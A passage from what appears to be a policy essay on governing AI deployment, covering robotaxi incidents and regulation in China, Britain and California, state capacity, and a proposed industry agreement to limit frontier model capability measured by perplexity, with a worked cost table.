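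Incidents can also reveal problems that nobody thought to regulate. China now has a national rule on lost connections and remote help, but it is uncertain whether the Wuhan stoppage led to it. The Chinese ministry had published a draft in February 2026, seven weeks before the stoppage, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). Wuhan may have made officials stricter about remote help, or they may have planned the rule all along. Shanghai's 15-minute deadline is more likely to be a response to Wuhan, where one passenger was stuck for nearly two hours, though the city has not confirmed the connection.

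Governments can learn from an incident only if they find out what happened, and for incidents abroad they need someone to tell them. Baidu has not disclosed the cause of the Wuhan stoppage, so a regulator in London cannot check whether the cars in Brent have the same fault. The UN rules would help because they will require manufacturers to report serious safety events to the authorities. A UN task force on exchanging information about driving scenarios will hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026. Its usefulness will depend on how much governments and companies are willing to share about their failures.

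### Can capable states be both fast and safe?

Licensing, inspection and enforcement are part of state capacity, so a capable government might not have to choose between speed and safety. With staff who can judge AI systems, it can approve good ones quickly, and it can take risks with new ones because it can stop them. California fits this description fairly well. It let Waymo expand and later banned it only from freeways.

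Britain shows that capacity does not guarantee speed. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law, worked on self-driving vehicles for four years, and its proposals led to one of the most thorough laws on the subject. Yet two years after Parliament passed the Act, the safety principles were still a draft and London's robotaxis had safety operators. Caution may explain part of the delay, and the department may also have lacked staff or urgency. Meanwhile, Abu Dhabi used foreign companies' cars without waiting for any of the three sets of rules to take effect.

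Government capacity does not guarantee safety, as the Australian and Dutch welfare scandals showed. A government that runs its own AI benefits system would need an outside reviewer for its safety case, just as vehicle makers do.

Copying a rule is also much easier than enforcing it. A poor country could quickly translate the UN template, but it would still need people who can audit a company's safety management and find weaknesses in its simulations. Such a country therefore has good reason to accept approvals from elsewhere, despite the loss of control, and to use its limited staff for local matters such as where robotaxis may stop.

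### What this means for limits on frontier models

If adapting to AI matters more than having the best model, a country should lose less by agreeing to limit how capable models become. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

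OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a model reads three words and had given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125)^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

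Like the vehicle rules, the proposal would require a company to prove something before it moves to the next stage. However, vehicle makers have to convince an inspector or a minister, while the AI companies would agree on limits among themselves. They would need an equally independent judge, and one with enough expertise may be harder to find than for cars.

The formula from the first section, share of tasks times gain per task, gives an idea of what a limit would cost. Suppose that better models would raise the gain per task from 30% to 36%, and that a limit prevents this:

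| | Country with AI on 20% of tasks | Country with AI on 50% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain without the limit | 7.2% | 18% |
| Total gain with the limit | 6% | 15% |
| Loss | 1.2 points | 3 points |
| Uptake needed to make up the loss | 24% | 60% |

The country that has adapted best loses the most from limits, because it would have used the better model on more tasks. Adaptation matters more in the sense that a country with low uptake can easily make up the loss by spreading AI to another 4% of its tasks. The United States is partly in this position, because only a third of its working-age population uses AI. But its companies sell frontier models to the rest of the world, and the formula leaves out the income they would lose.

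Limits would also have to bind the countries that have frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China. Singapore and the Emirates would give up little by signing an agreement because they have few such developers. Much of China's AI Plus plan is about using AI, so Beijing may have less reason to resist a limit than a government that thinks everything depends on having the best model.

Security is the strongest objection. In ordinary work, a country gains from AI even if its neighbour has a better model, but the outcome of a cyberattack depends on whose model is better. A limit that everybody obeys holds back attackers as well as defenders, so it need not leave anyone worse off. If one state cheats, defenders elsewhere face attackers with stronger models than their own. In the simulated network attack described earlier, the best American models got much further than a leading open-weight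 one, so such a gap could matter a great deal. A government would therefore be reckless to accept a limit that it could not verify, however well it had adapted its public services. The perplexity measure makes verification harder, because a company that can game it could appear to comply while its models kept improving.

Limits on frontier models would also do little to reduce many deployment risks. They would not have prevented Robodebt, the Wuhan stoppage or Waymo's drives into construction zones. A country that spreads AI quickly through its roads and offices will have more systems that can fail in these ways. It would need inspectors, safety cases and the power to suspend a service even if every AI company kept to the limits.
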